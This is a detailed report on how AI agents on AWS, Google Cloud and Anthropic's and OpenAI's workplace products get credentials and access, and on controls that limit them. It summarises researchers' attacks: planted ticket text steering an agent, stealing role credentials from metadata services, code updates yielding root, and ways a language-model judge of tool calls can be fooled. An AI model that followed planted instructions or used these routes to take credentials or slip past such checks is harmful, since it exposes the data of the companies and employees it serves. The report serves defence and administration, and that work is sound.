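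An agent that people use in Slack must have shared connections for all its apps. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that Slack can't pause a run for each user to sign in. Anyone who can call the agent in a Slack channel may therefore be able to use the shared account's access.

Anthropic avoids this in Claude Tag, which lets colleagues ask Claude for help in a shared channel. People connect their accounts beforehand on Claude's website, through links called connectors. When someone makes a request, Claude can use that person's connectors but nobody else's, and it records its actions under that person's name. If the finance manager and a dispatcher both ask about the showroom plan, only the manager's request can use the manager's connection to the folder. The dispatcher might still see the answer to the manager's request if Claude posts it in the channel.

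Before Claude first uses someone's connectors in a channel, it asks for their permission in a message only they can see. If they choose "Allow", Claude can use the connectors as the task requires, but it checks with them before posting anything that looks sensitive. In a private conversation, Claude can use the connectors without first asking for this permission. When Claude starts work itself, such as a routine task, Anthropic has it use the channel's own access and never a person's connectors.

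| | Workspace agents (OpenAI) | Claude Tag (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Access for a request in a shared channel | A shared account, the same for everyone | The connectors of the person asking |
| Access when nobody is asking | Depends on the accounts that the agent uses | The channel's own |
| Default confirmation | Before each action that changes something | Before first using a person's connectors in a channel |

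Anthropic lets company administrators set further limits on connectors by marking actions as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. For example, they can let Claude search email but not send it. Employees can't override these settings. Roles can also have their own limits, which affect only members with a custom role, and Anthropic applies whichever limit is stricter. An administrator who tests a connector from their own account may therefore see fewer restrictions than other employees.

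### How much of a person's access a task needs

The best argument for delegation is that a company has already decided what its employees may access. A delegated agent adds no new grants for an administrator to track, and an employee who loses access to payroll also loses it through the agent. By contrast, WorkOS points out that an agent on a shared service account keeps its access even when the company demotes or dismisses the people who use it.

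The change isn't always immediate, because a token the agent already holds may work until it expires. Anthropic lets companies manage connectors through their own identity provider, and says in a post that administrators can then use shorter-lived tokens so that a departing employee's access ends sooner.

Delegation also shows whose authority the agent used, though this can be misleading. In AppOmni's test, the administrator asked for help with one ticket, and the agent copied a different ticket for an attacker. A log that recorded only the administrator's name would lead an investigator to blame the wrong person. To show what happened, the log would also need to identify the agent and include the text it had read.

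The main weakness of borrowed access is that people usually have far more access than any one task requires. A payroll manager who wants an overtime total needs one file but may be able to open thousands. An administrator needs broad permissions for emergencies, but an unmasked ServiceNow agent acting for that administrator gets all of them even when it is only categorising a printer ticket.

An attacker can also wait for a user with more access. Suppose that 20 people handle tickets, two of them are administrators, and each working day one of the 20, chosen at random, asks an agent to review the open tickets. The chance that an administrator has run the agent on a planted ticket within *n* days is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 52% after seven days and 90% after 22. Most runs would give the attacker only an ordinary employee's access, but one run by an administrator could be enough.

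A role mask that left out administration would help, because planted text could no longer make the agent give someone the administrator role. It might not stop an agent from copying a confidential ticket, since an agent that handles tickets has to read and update them. Separate teams would have kept the categorising agent from recruiting one that could write to other records.

For a narrow, repetitive task like this, a fixed identity may be safer than delegation. The retailer could give the categorising agent an account that can read tickets in the general queue and change only their category. Planted text could still make the agent choose the wrong category, but the agent couldn't open confidential tickets, even when an administrator ran it. The retailer would have to limit who could use the agent, because any user could read the general queue through it. Delegation is better for an assistant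 that searches its user's email and calendar, because a fixed account serving everyone would need access to every mailbox in the company.

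## How credentials reach an agent, and who else can obtain them

An agent needs a credential to prove its identity to other services. Developers have often given programs a password or long-lived key in a file, which anyone who copied the file could also use. Managed agent platforms supply short-lived credentials while the agent runs, so nobody has to store a secret. But someone else can still obtain those credentials by getting code to run alongside the agent, or use the agent's access if they have permission to change or run it.

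### The metadata service

A *metadata service* gives programs information about the machine they run on, including credentials for the identity attached to that machine. When the furniture retailer's order agent runs on AWS and needs to read the orders table, it gets access like this:

1. The agent's code, usually through a standard AWS library, sends a request to a fixed local address.
2. The metadata service returns temporary credentials for the agent's execution role, which AgentCore has already assumed.
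3. The code signs its database request with those credentials.
4. The database service checks what the role permits.

Google's agents get access tokens for their service agent or service account in a similar way.

The metadata service can identify the machine a request comes from, but it cannot determine whether the agent's own code sent it. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that "any code or actor" inside the virtual machine can get the role's credentials. That includes any library the developer installed, any script the model has just written, and any command an intruder runs.

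AWS has a newer version of the service that requires a program to obtain a session token before requesting anything else. In *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore Runtime*, Trend Micro, which sells cloud security products, recommends making this version mandatory. It should help when an agent has a tool that only fetches web pages, because planted text could give the tool the local address, but the tool couldn't make the special type of request needed to get a token. Code running on the machine can get the token and use it, as BeyondTrust did in its tests.

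### Isolation between virtual machines

AgentCore normally runs each user session in its own *microVM*, a small virtual machine with separate memory and files, and destroys it when the session ends. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, code in a microVM can't escape it or reach other customers' workloads. This separates one dispatcher's session from another's, but hostile code can still obtain credentials inside its own microVM and use them to access databases and file stores elsewhere without escaping.

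A sandbox with restricted network access has the same weakness. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* examined a code interpreter that couldn't connect to some AWS services but could still read stored files. It read them through AWS's ordinary storage interface, so the role's credentials had to be available inside the sandbox. The researchers realised that an attacker who extracted the credentials could use the role from outside, including permissions that the network restrictions had made unusable inside the sandbox.

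Since August 2026, AWS has also let customers run agents on larger machines in their own accounts, where several agents can share one machine. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that any code on such a machine can read the credentials of every agent there. If the retailer puts its order agent and payroll agent together, each can obtain the other's role:

> reach of either agent = P(order role) ∪ P(payroll role)

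Sharing a machine would undo much of any work the retailer had done to narrow those two roles. AWS advises customers against running agents in the same session if they need different permissions, because agents in the same session on this service share a machine.

### XM Cyber's tests on Google Cloud

An attacker with permission to replace an agent's code doesn't need to find a flaw in the agent. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) tested this on Google's agent platform. They published the research through XM Cyber, which sells software that finds routes an attacker could take through a company's systems.

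Unit 42 had deployed a hostile agent of its own, but XM Cyber's attack starts with an agent that the customer already runs. The attacker has permission to update agents:

1. The attacker replaces the agent's code with a version that contains a hostile tool. In the test, the researchers hid it in a currency converter.
2. The attacker or an ordinary user asks the agent something that makes it use the tool, which gives the attacker control of the machine running the agent.
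3. The attacker requests a token from the metadata service and receives one for Google's default service agent.

With the token, the attacker could read all chat sessions, the agents' memories, and files in the project's storage buckets. The researchers' method for updating an agent requires a bucket to hold the new code, but they found that a public bucket in any account would work, so the attacker needed no storage permissions in the victim's project.

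XM Cyber's other test involved Ray on Vertex AI, a Google service that spreads machine learning work across a cluster of machines. The cluster's main machine runs under another Google-managed identity, the Custom Code Service Agent. According to Google Cloud's *Service agents*, this identity has a role that applies to the whole project.

The researchers found that someone with the read-only Vertex AI Viewer role could use Google's website to open a command window on the main machine. The window gave them root access (full control of the machine), and they could then get the service agent's token.

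The service agent's role includes permission to create tokens for other service accounts, which could have exposed much more, but the token's OAuth scopes blocked those operations. The scopes still allowed reading and writing in storage buckets and BigQuery, so a user with a read-only role could change the company's data.

The Ray finding is the more worrying of the two, although it affects only customers with a Ray cluster. An administrator who lets someone update an agent should expect that person can run code, even if they overlook which identity the code will use. Few administrators would expect a viewer to be able to run code. Google told XM Cyber that both services were "working as intended".

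### BeyondTrust's tests on AWS

In March 2026, AWS added a feature that runs commands directly inside an agent's microVM, for jobs that don't need a language model, such as tests and software builds. BeyondTrust found that a person with the permission for this feature, `InvokeAgentRuntimeCommand`, could run a command as root and receive the execution role's credentials in the response.

The command bypasses the model and any filters on its prompts and answers. But the attacker needs the agent's full resource name, and the agent must accept callers who sign in with AWS permissions. Agents set up to accept an identity provider's tokens reject the command.

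BeyondTrust got credentials the same way from a *harness*, AWS's ready-made agent program for which customers choose a model and tools. It also got them from code interpreters and hosted browsers. Customers can create an interpreter or browser without a role, which leaves no credentials to steal, but agents and harnesses must have a role.

In each case, an attacker can target something that already exists or create something new. For agents, the two options compare like this:

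| | Existing agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions needed | Permission to run commands | Permission to run commands, create the agent and attach the role |
| Role the attacker gets | The one the agent already has | Any role that the attacker may attach and AgentCore may assume |
| What CloudTrail records by default | Nothing about the command | The new agent and its role, but not the command |

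Suppose the retailer runs only the order agent, but the retailer's account also contains a role for a payroll agent that nobody has deployed. The attacker can get access to orders by running a command in the order agent. They could also get access to salaries by creating a new agent with the payroll role, but this requires more permissions and leaves more evidence.

Customers can configure CloudTrail to record the command calls, but not the text of the commands. AWS automatically creates a separate log that includes the text for agents and harnesses, but the customer has to set one up for an interpreter. AWS offers no log of what an attacker does inside a hosted browser session.

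Some customers may have granted the command permission without realising it. AWS's full-access policy for AgentCore includes it, as does any policy that uses an asterisk to allow all AgentCore actions. If the retailer wrote such a policy in January 2026, its developers would have gained the permission in March without anyone editing the policy.

AWS recommends that an execution role have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the agent. Stolen credentials would then give those users nothing new. For an agent with *n* users, the rule is:

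> P(role) ⊆ P(user 1) ∩ P(user 2) ∩ … ∩ P(user *n*)

The sign ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. If dispatchers can read orders and delivery routes, and accountants can read orders and invoices, an agent for both groups must be limited to reading orders. If the retailer then opens the agent to showroom staff who can't read orders, the agent's role must be empty.

That is too strict for many agents, because companies often want an agent to answer narrow questions from data that its users can't open. The rule would be more practical if it applied only to people who can run commands in the agent or change its code. AWS separately advises customers not to let everyone who can invoke an agent run commands in it. People who can only send messages still need some limits, since AWS warns that anyone who passes a harness's sign-in check can reach its tools.

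### The right to attach an identity

Cloud providers have a check against one of these attacks, in which someone creates a new resource under a more powerful identity. A developer needs one permission to create the resource and another to attach the identity. AWS calls the second permission PassRole, and Google Cloud includes it in the Service Account User role.

AWS lists PassRole among the permissions needed to create or update an agent, so a developer who can't pass the payroll role can't attach it to the order agent. An attack like XM Cyber's, which changes an existing agent's code, should also require PassRole on AWS. But PassRole doesn't protect against someone running a command on an existing agent, which requires only the permission to run commands because the agent already has its role.

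How well the check works also depends on the limits the customer sets. BeyondTrust blames most accidental cases of excess privilege on PassRole permissions that are broader than deployment requires, though it gives no figures. AWS's standard policy for AgentCore users grants a broad PassRole permission through a rule based on role names.

On Google's agent platform, a developer needs the Service Account User role to deploy an agent with a custom service account. Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources* explains that Google also logs who attached which account.

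Google's default service agent doesn't appear to have this protection. Google doesn't state this outright, but several pieces of evidence support it:

- Google's general instructions for attaching accounts cover "user-managed" service accounts, and Google manages the service agent itself.
- The setup guide for Agent Runtime requires the Service Account User role only for a custom account.
- Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, a Chinese version of its access guide from 2025, explains that users with certain Vertex AI permissions can create resources that run as service agents.
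- XM Cyber reduced the attacker's permissions as far as it could, and names only the permission to update agents as the starting point.

The safer choice therefore has a check that the default lacks. An administrator might refuse to let a developer use the payroll agent's service account, but the developer could still reach payroll files in the project's buckets by leaving the identity setting blank.

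Google has treated a similar gap in other services as a problem. Google Cloud lists services, including App Engine and Dataflow, where users could once run code under a default account without permission to attach that account. It acknowledges that these users might have gained "elevated, non-obvious permissions". Google now requires that permission for the listed services, although some older organisations still have the previous behaviour. Vertex AI isn't on the list, possibly because its service agents belong to Google, whereas customers can control access to the default accounts used by the listed services.

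With Google's agent identity, each agent gets a new identity rather than an existing one that a developer attaches. Other principals can't impersonate this identity, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. If someone deletes an agent and deploys a replacement with the same name, the replacement gets a different identity and none of the old agent's individual grants.

Updates remain a risk because anyone who can update an agent can choose what code uses its access, including access that an administrator granted before the agent had any code. The retailer should be as careful about who can update the payroll agent as it is about who can read payroll data.

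### Tokens bound to a certificate

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has it until it expires. Google makes the tokens of agent identities harder to steal by tying them to the place where the agent runs:

1. When a customer deploys an agent, Google gives it a certificate that proves its identity. The certificate is valid for 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.
2. The agent requests an access token, and Google binds the token cryptographically to that certificate.
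3. The agent calls a Google service over *mutual TLS*, an encrypted connection in which each side uses a certificate to prove its identity.
4. Google's Context-Aware Access policy checks that the token belongs to the certificate on the connection.

If an attacker copies the token and uses it elsewhere, Google Cloud returns error 401 with the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met".

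The check works differently if the customer uses Agent Gateway, a Google service in preview that controls an agent's traffic. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, so the service behind it can't use that connection to check the certificate. Google Cloud's *Context-Aware Access agent security* describes a second method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, for requests that go through the gateway. Google creates one signed proof when it gives the agent its identity and another when the agent makes a request. Context-Aware Access then verifies that both proofs came from the same private key.

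Customers can turn the protection off, for instance to let several agents share a token, by setting `GOOGLE_API_PREVENT_AGENT_TOKEN_SHARING_FOR_GCP_SERVICES` to false when they create the agent. Google strongly discourages this because it exposes the agent to credential theft. The setting is part of the agent's deployment configuration, so a developer may be able to change it without an administrator noticing.

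Binding helps only against some attackers:

| What the attacker has done | Ordinary token | Bound token |
|---|---|---|
| Copied a token to another machine | Can use it until it expires | Gets an error |
| Run code inside the agent's runtime | Can use the agent's permissions | Can use the agent's permissions |
| Planted text that the agent follows | Can misuse the agent's tools | Can misuse the agent's tools |

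A valid certificate shows that a request came from the agent's runtime, but not that the agent's own code made it. If someone added XM Cyber's hostile tool to an agent with its own identity, the tool could read the orders table from inside the runtime and send the contents out without the token leaving the runtime. Binding would still make the attack less convenient, because the attacker would need continued access to the runtime and would lose it when the retailer stopped the agent.

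Google describes this protection for agent identities, and agents that use the default service agent don't appear to have it. Even an agent with its own identity may use some tokens that an attacker could copy. Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents* says that agents on Cloud Run, another Google service that can host them, send unbound identity tokens by default when they call one another, although customers can choose bound ones. A copied identity token is less useful than a copied access token because it works only for the service it was made for.

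AWS's release notes up to November 2026 list no equivalent binding for an execution role's credentials. For AgentCore, AWS mainly advises keeping roles narrow and limiting who can run code. The session restrictions AWS introduced in October limit access to data, which could reduce what stolen credentials can reach, but they don't tie the credentials to a machine.

### Tokens that belong to users

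When an agent acts for a person, hostile code may be able to reach that person's token. Google can keep the token out of the runtime when customers combine agent identity with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, its workplace AI service. Google encrypts the user's credentials and decrypts them only at the gateway, so the agent never has a usable copy. Hostile code might still be able to send requests through the gateway while the agent is running.

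On AWS, an attacker might get another user's token by supplying that user's identifier. AgentCore has two ways to identify the user for whom an agent needs a token. It can verify a signed token from the company's identity provider, or accept a plain-text user identifier without checking it with the provider. If the retailer's website passed along whatever identifier a visitor supplied, a dispatcher could enter the payroll manager's identifier and have the agent use the manager's connected accounts. AWS recommends the signed token for production and advises customers who use plain identifiers to take them from the user's verified sign-in.

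AgentCore checks the format of a session identifier, but not whether the session belongs to the person making the request. If the retailer's website calls the agent under one AWS identity for all its users, the website has to match each user to their own sessions. Otherwise, a signed-in user who obtains someone else's session identifier could send requests into that person's session.

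## Ceilings that limit inherited access

A customer can narrow inherited access by rewriting roles one at a time, but a careless grant can later undo that work. A ceiling limits an agent's access regardless of what other rules grant, so an administrator can set one without first finding every route by which the agent gets access. An explicit denial also overrides other grants, but it lists what an agent may not do, while a ceiling defines the most it may do.

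| Control | Who sets it | Covers agents on the platform's default identity? |
|---|---|---|
| Google deny policy | People with the Deny Admin role | Yes, through a rule about service agents |
| Google principal access boundary | The organisation's administrators | No |
| AWS permissions boundary | Whoever manages the account's roles | Yes, once someone attaches it to the role |
| AWS service control policy | Administrators of the company's AWS organisation | Yes |
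| Microsoft's list of blocked roles and permissions | Microsoft | Yes |

### Google's deny policies

A deny policy lists principals and the permissions they can't use. According to Google Cloud's *Deny policies*, the permission system checks these policies before any grants, so no role can override them. A policy applies to everything inside the project, folder of projects or organisation to which an administrator attaches it. Google Cloud's *Deny access to resources* tells customers to grant the Deny Admin role on the organisation, which should prevent most teams that deploy agents from removing their own limits.

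A deny policy can also cover the shared service agent. The furniture retailer could bar all service agents in a project from reading stored files, which would keep every agent that uses the default identity out of the payroll folder. The rule would also block any other Google service that reads files there through a service agent, unless the administrator exempted it.

Google lets customers deny only some permissions. A deny rule's condition can refer only to resource tags, so it can't depend on the agent's task or the time of day. The rule blocks only the permissions its author listed, although for some services an administrator can deny a whole group of permissions, including ones that Google adds later.

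It is easy to make mistakes when writing policies that limit access. Google Cloud gives an example policy that is supposed to stop all agents in an organisation from creating or deleting storage buckets. However, it lists the permissions for deleting buckets and creating roles, so an agent under this policy could still create a bucket.

### Principal access boundaries

By default, a Google Cloud principal can access any resource on which it has been granted a role, including resources that belong to other companies. A *principal access boundary* limits this to resources in listed projects, folders and organisations. If the retailer confines its agents to one project, a role mistakenly granted to them in the personnel department's project has no effect.

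The smallest unit a boundary can list is a project. If the payroll folder and the orders table are in the same project, a boundary allows both or neither, and the retailer would have to move payroll to another project to separate them.

Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* explains that an agent subject to two boundaries is eligible to access every resource listed in either one. Adding a second, stricter boundary therefore restricts nothing. To narrow access, an administrator has to edit or detach the first boundary. Detaching the last boundary makes the agent eligible to access all resources again.

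Each boundary has a version number that determines which permissions it can block. In June 2026 the default was version 3, but Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block* listed Secret Manager, which stores passwords and keys, only under version 4. So an agent with a default boundary could still read secrets in another project if it had a role there. Google can move a boundary to newer versions automatically, but advises against this because principals might unexpectedly lose access.

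Google Cloud's *IAM principals* shows that customers can't apply boundaries to service agents, the default identity. This is the most serious gap, because the ceiling doesn't limit the agents with the broadest inherited access on the platform. Boundaries do cover custom service accounts and agent identities, though Hemrajani described support for agent identities as a preview.

Google's example of a boundary for agents confines everyone in the organisation, including employees, to one folder. A customer that copied it could lock its own staff out of every other folder. Adding a condition that limits the boundary to agent identities would prevent this.

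### AWS's two ceilings

An administrator can attach a *permissions boundary* to a role to limit it to the permissions that both the boundary and the role's own policies allow. In *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, AWS recommends a boundary for every agent role because it still limits the role if someone later widens the role's policies.

A boundary that several agents share is weak at separating them from each other, because it has to allow whatever any of them needs:

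> shared boundary ⊇ needs of agent 1 ∪ needs of agent 2 ∪ … ∪ needs of agent *n*

If ten agents have the wildcard roles that AWS's toolkit generated, a shared boundary must allow access to all ten agents' memories, so each agent can still read the memories of the other nine. The retailer could write a separate boundary for each agent, but this takes about as much work as correcting the roles. Conditions based on resource tags might reduce the work.

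A permissions boundary limits the access a resource's own policy grants when that policy names the agent's role as the principal. AWS doesn't apply this limit if the policy names everyone as the principal and uses a condition to narrow the grant to that role. Anyone with permission to remove a role's boundary can also remove its limits on all of the role's access.

A *service control policy* works one level up, capping every user and role in the accounts it covers, including the root user, an account's most powerful login. AWS recommends using these policies to block actions that no agent should ever take. They don't limit service-linked roles, but this exemption matters less than Google's because customers' agents run under execution roles, which the policies do limit. Service control policies also don't apply to the organisation's management account, so companies shouldn't run agents there.

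Neither ceiling changes from task to task. AWS suggests *session policies* for individual tasks, which narrow temporary credentials for 15 to 60 minutes. For example, the order agent could get credentials that cover one table while it answers one question. However, AgentCore has already given the agent's code the full execution role. If hostile code can still use that role, the narrower credentials don't limit it.

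### Microsoft's fixed list

Microsoft's main ceiling is a list of blocked roles and Graph permissions. Administrators can't override the list, but it doesn't cover Azure roles. A blueprint's inheritable settings are only a partial ceiling because they don't limit access granted directly to an agent.

Customers can set their own limits with Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of rules about when Entra issues tokens. A rule can stop an agent from getting a token for a service, but it can't remove individual permissions from a token. The retailer could use a rule to block a suspicious agent, but not to let a showroom agent read profiles while blocking its access to email.

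### An example with 40 permissions

Suppose an agent inherits 40 permissions and uses six. An administrator sets a ceiling of 15 permissions that include those six. If the agent already had all 15, the result is:

| | Permissions | Used | Unneeded | Share unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ceiling | 40 | 6 | 34 | 85% |
| After the ceiling | 15 | 6 | 9 | 60% |

The ceiling removes 25 of the 34 unneeded permissions, or about 74%, and the agent keeps working. But the other nine still make up most of the permissions it has left.

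The agent may not have inherited all 15. If it had inherited only ten, it would keep all ten, including four (40%) it didn't need. It can be left with anywhere from six to 15.

Every permission counts equally in these percentages, although one of the nine unneeded ones might let the agent read payroll. An administrator should check which permissions remain before being reassured by the number removed.

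### Checking each tool call

The order agent may need to look up refunds but never issue them, even though the same service does both. A *gateway* between an agent and its tools can enforce that limit by checking each call.

On AWS, customers write access rules in Cedar, a policy language, and attach them to AgentCore Gateway. When an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway returns only those the caller may use. When the agent calls a tool, a policy engine checks the call against the rules, and the gateway forwards it only if they permit it.

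The gateway needs three permissions of its own to do this. If they're missing, the gateway denies every tool call, even those that a rule permits, according to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*. This is the safer way to fail, but it can stop every agent that depends on the gateway. The failure is easy to trigger because the AgentCore CLI creates the gateway's role without these permissions, and the customer has to add them.

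Customers can first run the engine in a log-only mode, which doesn't block anything. If one of the three permissions is missing, this mode can fail without showing an error, and the problem appears only when the customer starts enforcing the rules. A log with no errors is therefore weak evidence that the rules work. The retailer should also send a call that the rules forbid and check that the log records a denial.

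AWS has separate permissions for writing rules for one gateway and for all gateways, but its sample administrator role includes both. People who write rules also need permission to call the gateway, because AWS checks each new rule against the gateway's tools. This is awkward for a security team that wants its rule-writers to have no access to the tools.

Each gateway has a single execution role, which has to cover everything its tools need. The retailer would be putting much of its agents' access in that one role and relying on Cedar rules to divide it. Those rules apply only to calls that go through the gateway. If the order agent's own role can read the payroll folder, the agent's code can open the folder directly.

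According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, Google's Agent Gateway blocks connections to unauthorised destinations, and it blocks tools and agents missing from the customer's registry unless the customer chooses to allow unregistered ones.

Administrators control the rest with *access policies*, which can contain both allow and deny rules, with deny rules taking precedence. Google Cloud's *IAM Access policies overview* gives the example of a support agent that may read tickets but may not update or delete customer records. A rule can refer to a tool by name or by a label that marks it as read-only or destructive. These labels are only hints, so if a tool that changes records is labeled read-only, a rule based on that label will allow the call.

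Google's gateway has gaps as well:

- It can read tool names and labels only in traffic that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. For other traffic, rules have to rely on details such as the destination.
- It doesn't enforce these policies on requests coming in to an agent, only on those going out.
- The policies identify agents by their agent identities, so an agent on the default service agent has no name of its own for a rule to use.

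Google recommends trying new policies in dry-run mode, in which the gateway logs forbidden calls but lets them through. It suggests doing this in a staging environment, a test copy of the real system. Staging is safe, but agents there may never make the unusual calls that real customers prompt, and any of those calls that the policy forbids would fail once it is enforced.

Google is extending the gateway beyond its own agent platform. In November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced a preview for agents on Google Kubernetes Engine, its service for running containers, and a limited preview for agents on other companies' clouds.

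### A language model as the judge

With all the controls above, the same request and rules always produce the same result. Google also offers *semantic governance policies*, which use a language model to assess whether a tool call is appropriate. Administrators write the rules in plain English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. By default, the model also checks whether the call fits what the user asked for.

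Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the process roughly like this:

1. The agent's model proposes a tool call.
2. The gateway intercepts the proposal and sends it to the policy engine, together with the user's request, the conversation, the available tools and the rules.
3. The engine's language model allows or denies the call and gives a reason.
4. If it denies the call, the gateway removes the proposal from the response before the agent's code receives it.

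Delegation alone doesn't stop an agent from following a planted instruction that the user's permissions allow. If the payroll manager asks about order 4417 and a planted delivery note contains an instruction to look up salaries, the manager's permissions allow both lookups. A judge that compares the salary lookup with the manager's question could refuse it because the manager asked only about the order.

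But the judge also reads the conversation, which may include the planted text. David C's doubts about language models therefore apply to it too, and Google gives no figures for how often it makes mistakes. A vague request also makes it harder to judge whether an action is what the user wanted. In Google's example, a user tells an agent to read new emails and "process what you can", and an attacker's email asks the agent to forward every message, which the judge could accept as a way of processing them.

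The judge also checks only the calls the model proposes. In XM Cyber's attack, the hostile code was inside a currency converter, so the proposed call would have looked harmless.

Google presents semantic governance as an addition to fixed permissions, which is the right way to use it. A fixed check inside the refund tool would enforce the $75 limit more reliably and at almost no cost. The semantic check, by contrast, takes 1,859 tokens to judge one refund in Google's sample log. Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

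The way a customer sets up an agent can leave its calls unchecked. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* warns that the engine doesn't support streamed responses and returns no verdict if the model's address doesn't match the one in the customer's settings. An agent must also be deployed with its own agent identity and a gateway connection. Customers can't add either later, so they would have to redeploy older agents that lack them to use this control.

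### Policies drawn from logs

None of these controls identifies which six of the 40 permissions an agent needs. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer can suggest them by generating a policy from the actions that a role has used, as recorded in CloudTrail logs. AWS recommends this as a starting point for agents' roles, with a review every quarter.

A log shows what an agent did during a certain period, which may not include everything it needs. Suppose a needed action happens at random, *r* times a year on average. The chance that it's missing from a log covering *d* days is:

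> P(missing) = e^(−*rd*/365)

| Average frequency | Missing from a 90-day log | Missing from a one-year log |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 5% | Less than 0.01% |
| Once a quarter | 37% | 2% |
| Once a year | 78% | 37% |

Jobs with a fixed date are easier, since a yearly stock count, for example, will appear in any full year's log. Emergency tasks are harder because they're rare and unpredictable.

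A longer log records more of these actions but is also more likely to include an attack. If planted text once made the order agent read a payroll file, the policy generated from the log may keep that permission as if the read were normal use. At the 2% yearly risk of takeover used earlier, the chance that the log includes a takeover is about 0.5% for 90 days and 2% for a year.

By default, CloudTrail logs omit some actions, such as an agent reading or writing its memories, so a policy based on those logs could leave out permissions that the agent uses constantly. An administrator might respond to the resulting errors by restoring the old wildcard. AWS warns against expanding an agent's permissions after an error without checking whether the access was legitimate.

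Shared identities also make logs less useful for setting permissions. If 12 agents use one service agent, a policy based on its logged activity must cover what all 12 did, so each agent keeps the permissions that the other 11 used.

In the example with 40 permissions, suppose that one of the six permissions in the log came from an attack, and that the agent needs two others that never appeared there. The agent then needs seven permissions, but the generated policy grants only five of them, plus the one from the attack. The ceiling of 15 wouldn't block that one, because it includes all six permissions that the agent used. A reviewer might notice that an order agent has no reason to read payroll. The two missing permissions are harder to spot, so the retailer should test rare and emergency tasks before it enforces the new policy.

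## How vendors document and change defaults

A vendor whose default draws criticism can leave it alone, explain it in the documentation, add a safer option, change the default for new agents only, or change it for existing agents as well.

Suppose the furniture retailer has ten agents on a default that lets them read all its stored files, and nobody there follows the vendor's announcements:

| Vendor's response | Effect if the retailer does nothing | What can break |
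|---|---|---|
| Explain the default | Every agent, old or new, can read the files | Nothing |
| Add a safer option | Every agent, old or new, can read the files | Nothing, until the retailer chooses the option and finds a permission missing |
| Change the default for new agents | The ten agents keep their access, and later ones start without it | Deployment scripts and tutorials that rely on the old access |
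| Change existing agents too | No agent can read the files until someone grants access | Working agents that read files, perhaps only once or twice a year |

A vendor's ability to change existing agents' permissions depends partly on who owns the roles that grant them. Google maintains the role held by its default service agent, so it could remove file access from every agent that uses that identity by editing one role. AWS can correct its starter toolkit, but the roles the toolkit has already generated belong to customers. To change existing agents' permissions, AWS would have to edit those roles itself or persuade customers to do so.

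### Google's setup page since July 2025

For its shared identity, Google has used the first two responses. The Traditional Chinese version of its setup page from July 2025, Google Cloud's *設定環境*, explained that agents run as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent and how to give that account more roles. It named no alternative. Later versions offer a choice:

| Version of the page | Identity if the developer sets nothing | Agent identity |
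|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Service agent | Not mentioned |
| April 9, 2026 | Service agent | Recommended, in preview |
| June 8, 2026 | Service agent | Recommended, without the preview label |
| August 7, 2026 | Service agent | Recommended |

The first date is the least certain because translations can lag behind the English original. The recommendation may be older than April, since Google Cloud's Korean version, apparently from January 2026, already included it.

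Google also made the safer option easier to use. In April, Google Cloud recommended that customers grant each new agent identity a role for using the project's quota. By June, it had dropped that step and was giving these agents their basic roles automatically, which removed one practical objection to making agent identity the default.

Another edit gave the shared identity more access. In June, customers who built their own container images had to let two accounts read them: the account their agent ran as and an account in Google's tenant project. In August, Google Cloud told these customers to grant the permission across the whole project to the default service agent, which is the shared identity. If the retailer gave its payroll agent a separate identity but packaged that agent in its own container, following the August instructions would also let every agent still on the shared identity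 read the project's container images.

The default probably hasn't changed since August. Google Cloud recorded no change to it in the platform's release notes between March 31 and November 23, 2026. But the notes are incomplete, because Google announced in them on April 22 that agent identity was generally available and never mentioned there that it had started granting the basic roles automatically.

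Google also had an opportunity to change the default in September, when it released version 2.0.1 of the software that developers use to deploy agents. Google labeled the release "Breaking", so developers already had to expect to revise their code. Google Cloud's *Agent Runtime SDK migration guide* covers renamed modules and new ways of calling them, but mentions no new default identity.

That same month, Google Cloud described agent identity as "a more secure principal than service accounts". Google therefore recommends an option it considers safer than its own default, but customers have to switch to it themselves.

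### Replies to researchers

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 reported the toolkit's wildcard roles to AWS on November 17, 2025. AWS replied the next day that it was investigating, asked for more details on December 14, and clarified its position on January 28, 2026, about ten weeks after the report. It also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were "designed for development and testing purposes" and not recommended for production.

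Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, also reported the same roles to AWS in December 2025, according to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, which summarises an article in The Register. Researchers at Zenity Labs had found that a single prompt could make an agent reveal its role's credentials through the older version of the metadata service.

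AWS had moved AgentCore entirely to the newer metadata service by February 2026, which fixed one part of that problem. It didn't address the other part, the excessive permissions, until September at the earliest, about ten months after Unit 42's report. This fits Torkura's description of the wildcards in June, but it doesn't show what happened to roles that the toolkit had already created.

One likely reason for the difference is that AWS runs the metadata service itself, and most programs reach it through standard libraries that support the newer version. Narrowing a role is more likely to stop a customer's agent from working.

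Warnings can also become harder to find. By December 3, 2026, AWS's permissions page covered the newer AgentCore CLI instead of the starter toolkit, and its warning about development and testing now concerned the permissions of the person deploying an agent. A customer with an old generated role could read that warning without realising that the agent's own role was a problem.

Customers can easily miss advice in documentation, as the same page shows. In the introduction, AWS warns that its full-access policy includes permission to request tokens with unverified user identifiers. It advises customers whose production applications have signed tokens to deny this permission explicitly. Further down, AWS's sample execution role for container-based agents includes the same permission, although only for the named agent, so a developer who copies the sample without reading the introduction may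 grant the permission without knowing about the warning.

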